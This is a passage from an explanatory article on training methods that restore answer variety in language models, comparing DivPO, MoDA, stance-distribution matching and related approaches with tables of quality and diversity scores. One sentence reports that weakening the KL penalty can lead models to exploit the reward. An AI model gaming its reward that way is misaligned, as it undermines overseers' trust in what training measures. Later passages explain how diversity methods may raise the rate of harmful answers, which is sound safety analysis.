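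Stories required more of a compromise between quality and variety. When the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title, DivPO at ρ = 30 per cent produced 74.6 per cent more variety than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. The researchers then had the original assistant write full stories from the keywords.

| Source of keywords | Unique words in 16 stories | Quality score |
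|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

No DivPO setting beat the original assistant on both quality and variety. Raising ρ increased variety but lowered quality. A reward model scored the quality, so the table cannot show which stories readers would prefer.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

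The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight. Training then maximises

expected reward + α × entropy(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

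Cross-entropy is higher when the model gives answers that the reference finds improbable. With α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. In general, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α)

For the coffee jokes with their original rewards and β = 0.1, increasing α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the pun's share from 78 to about 59 per cent and raises the riddle's to 28 and the anecdote's to 14. This is like raising the sampling temperature for whole answers, so the answers keep the same order of probability and the chance of nonsense does not rise at every token.

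For opinions, doubling α may achieve little. If 80 per cent of raters prefer view A and the reference model is neutral, A still gets 99.9 per cent of answers with α = 0.2. The shares match the raters' preferences only when α reaches 1.

Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO-style version on Mistral 7B. The trained model gave more varied chat answers, was better calibrated and solved more hard mathematics problems over repeated attempts. But quality fell when α was large, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the training data, and the researchers suspect that much of this was random error. A model that reproduced every disagreement would also reproduce those errors, so favouring the majority to some extent improves reliability.

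Weakening the KL penalty as a whole is riskier. *SAGE* (2026) summarises earlier RLVR work as showing that this can help models solve more problems over many attempts, but often destabilises training, lowers first-attempt accuracy or leads models to exploit the reward.

In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues try to train a broader set of abilities: adapting to information in the prompt, covering the range of valid answers and producing those answers in the right proportions. For example, if 30 per cent of a town's residents cycle to work, a model simulating residents should say it cycles in about 30 per cent of its answers. They built a dataset for training and testing these abilities, and report the first method to match target proportions better than pretrained models do. If this result holds widely, training could improve on the base model's variety, not only preserve it.

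### Choosing how often each view appears

In stance-distribution matching, the developer states the desired proportions outright. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the RLHF objective:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each view, q is the target, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best compromise gives each view a share proportional to

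p_RLHF^(1 − a) × q^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would express view A in 98 per cent of answers and view B in 2 per cent, while the target is 60:40. If λ equals β, the split is about 90:10, and if λ is nine times β, it is about 68:32. The method changes only how often each view appears. If RLHF has reduced the case for B to one stock argument, readers will see that argument more often but won't see any new ones.

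One AI judge picks out the prompts that involve the chosen issue, and another places the answers on a scale between the two sides. The method pools these ratings across prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60:40 target by always taking side A on 60 per cent of questions and side B on the rest, so everyone who asked the same question would still get the same view. Dierking and colleagues think the pooled target may be the more natural one, since a model has little need to vary its answer when someone repeats a request.

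They ran two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each test, they rewarded one side of a cultural value and set a target for a different value. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

They also don't specify how to choose the target. A developer could base it on an opinion survey, but would still have to decide which country to survey and what to do when opinion changes. Giving every position an equal share would put fringe positions on the same footing as widely held ones. Neither rule suits factual questions, because a model shouldn't repeat a mistake just because many people believe it.

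Other methods also set a target, but less visibly. With α = 1 and a neutral reference, Slocum and colleagues' method lets the hired raters set the proportions. MARA gives every text above a threshold an equal share. An explicit target at least lets outsiders inspect and object to the choice. For contested questions, a developer could set one with input from the people affected and still let individual users ask for a different view.

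### Base models, creative modes and personas

A developer can also offer variety through separate products or settings. The simplest way is to publish the base model alongside the assistant. Alibaba did this for several Qwen3 models, which let Li and colleagues start their mathematics training from base weights. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3 at each stage of training. OpenAI gave much narrower access to GPT-4's base model, letting Zhao and colleagues use it for research.

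Base weights give skilled users everything that post-training removed, including the errors. They are more useful to a researcher who wants to try another training method than to a novelist who wants a good second draft. They also lack the assistant's safety training, and a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

A creative mode is easier to use. Software could send factual questions to the standard mode and requests for gift ideas to a mode with several roles. Generating six answers takes more computation than generating one, but the software could instead assign each user one role at random. Different people would then get different ideas without asking for them. Mode-conditioned training shows that one small model can support both modes, although nobody has tested random role assignment with many users.

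Personas and custom instructions rely more on the user. ChatGPT had a personalisation setting in October 2026, which Sargent turned off before his dinner test. Such settings can make answers suit one person better, but only if the model is still steerable, and many people who choose the same persona may still get the same story. Sampling controls are less dependable because some recent models don't let users change the temperature.

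### Is the extra variety free?

Some of the loss in variety seems avoidable. Ordinary training can discard good answers for no benefit, and DARLING's mathematics results show that a different reward can keep more of them while improving accuracy. But results vary in the most useful comparison of several methods on one model. *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained Qwen3-8B with its own method, MoDA, and with two rivals, keeping the model's extended reasoning turned off.

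| Qwen3-8B | Embedding distance | Average on seven ability tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.164 | 62.9% | 78.4% |
| DARLING, chat prompts | 0.229 | 62.7% | 73.0% |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.312 | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 77.3% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Every method increased variety but made the model at least slightly worse at following instructions. The team may have tuned its own method more carefully than the others, so the ranking needs an independent check.

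MoDA's apparent gain in ability should also be interpreted cautiously. More than 80 per cent of it came from two of the seven tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, where the original assistant had scored unusually low. With reasoning on, the average rose by only one point, and the score on school mathematics fell from 90 to 84 per cent. The ability tests used the standard mode, while the diversity tests used the roles, so the high average does not show that the varied answers were good. On NoveltyBench, which scored the role answers, quality fell by nearly a third with reasoning on.

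One of MoDA's diversity scores is suspiciously high. With reasoning on, its answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.91, slightly more than the median of about 0.89 between answers to unrelated prompts in *Artificial Hivemind*. The embeddings may not be comparable, but some of MoDA's answers may have had little to do with the prompt.

None of these experiments reproduces the full training of a leading assistant. Researchers tested MARA, DivPO, MoDA, stance-distribution matching and Slocum and colleagues' method on language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tested DARLING on models with up to 70 billion, but as a short extra training stage on a finished assistant. Later training for safety or software tasks could make the model's responses less varied again.

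Much of the narrowing is also deliberate because, as Dierking and colleagues point out, post-training exists partly to make undesirable behaviour rare. A method that promotes rare answers therefore relies heavily on the reward model to screen out bad ones, and reward models are prone to misjudge unusual text. Suppose a harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely than a good one under the reference model, and the reward model mistakenly gives both the same score. Ordinary RLHF would keep the harmful answer 1,000 times less likely, whereas MARA, with β = 0.1, would add 0.69 to its score and make the two equally likely.

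The main experiments with MARA, DARLING, DivPO and MoDA did not measure how often the models complied with harmful requests, though *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges the risk of unsafe or misleading answers. Testing one answer per request would not be enough. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, it would appear 99 per cent safe in that test, but someone who asked 50 times would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
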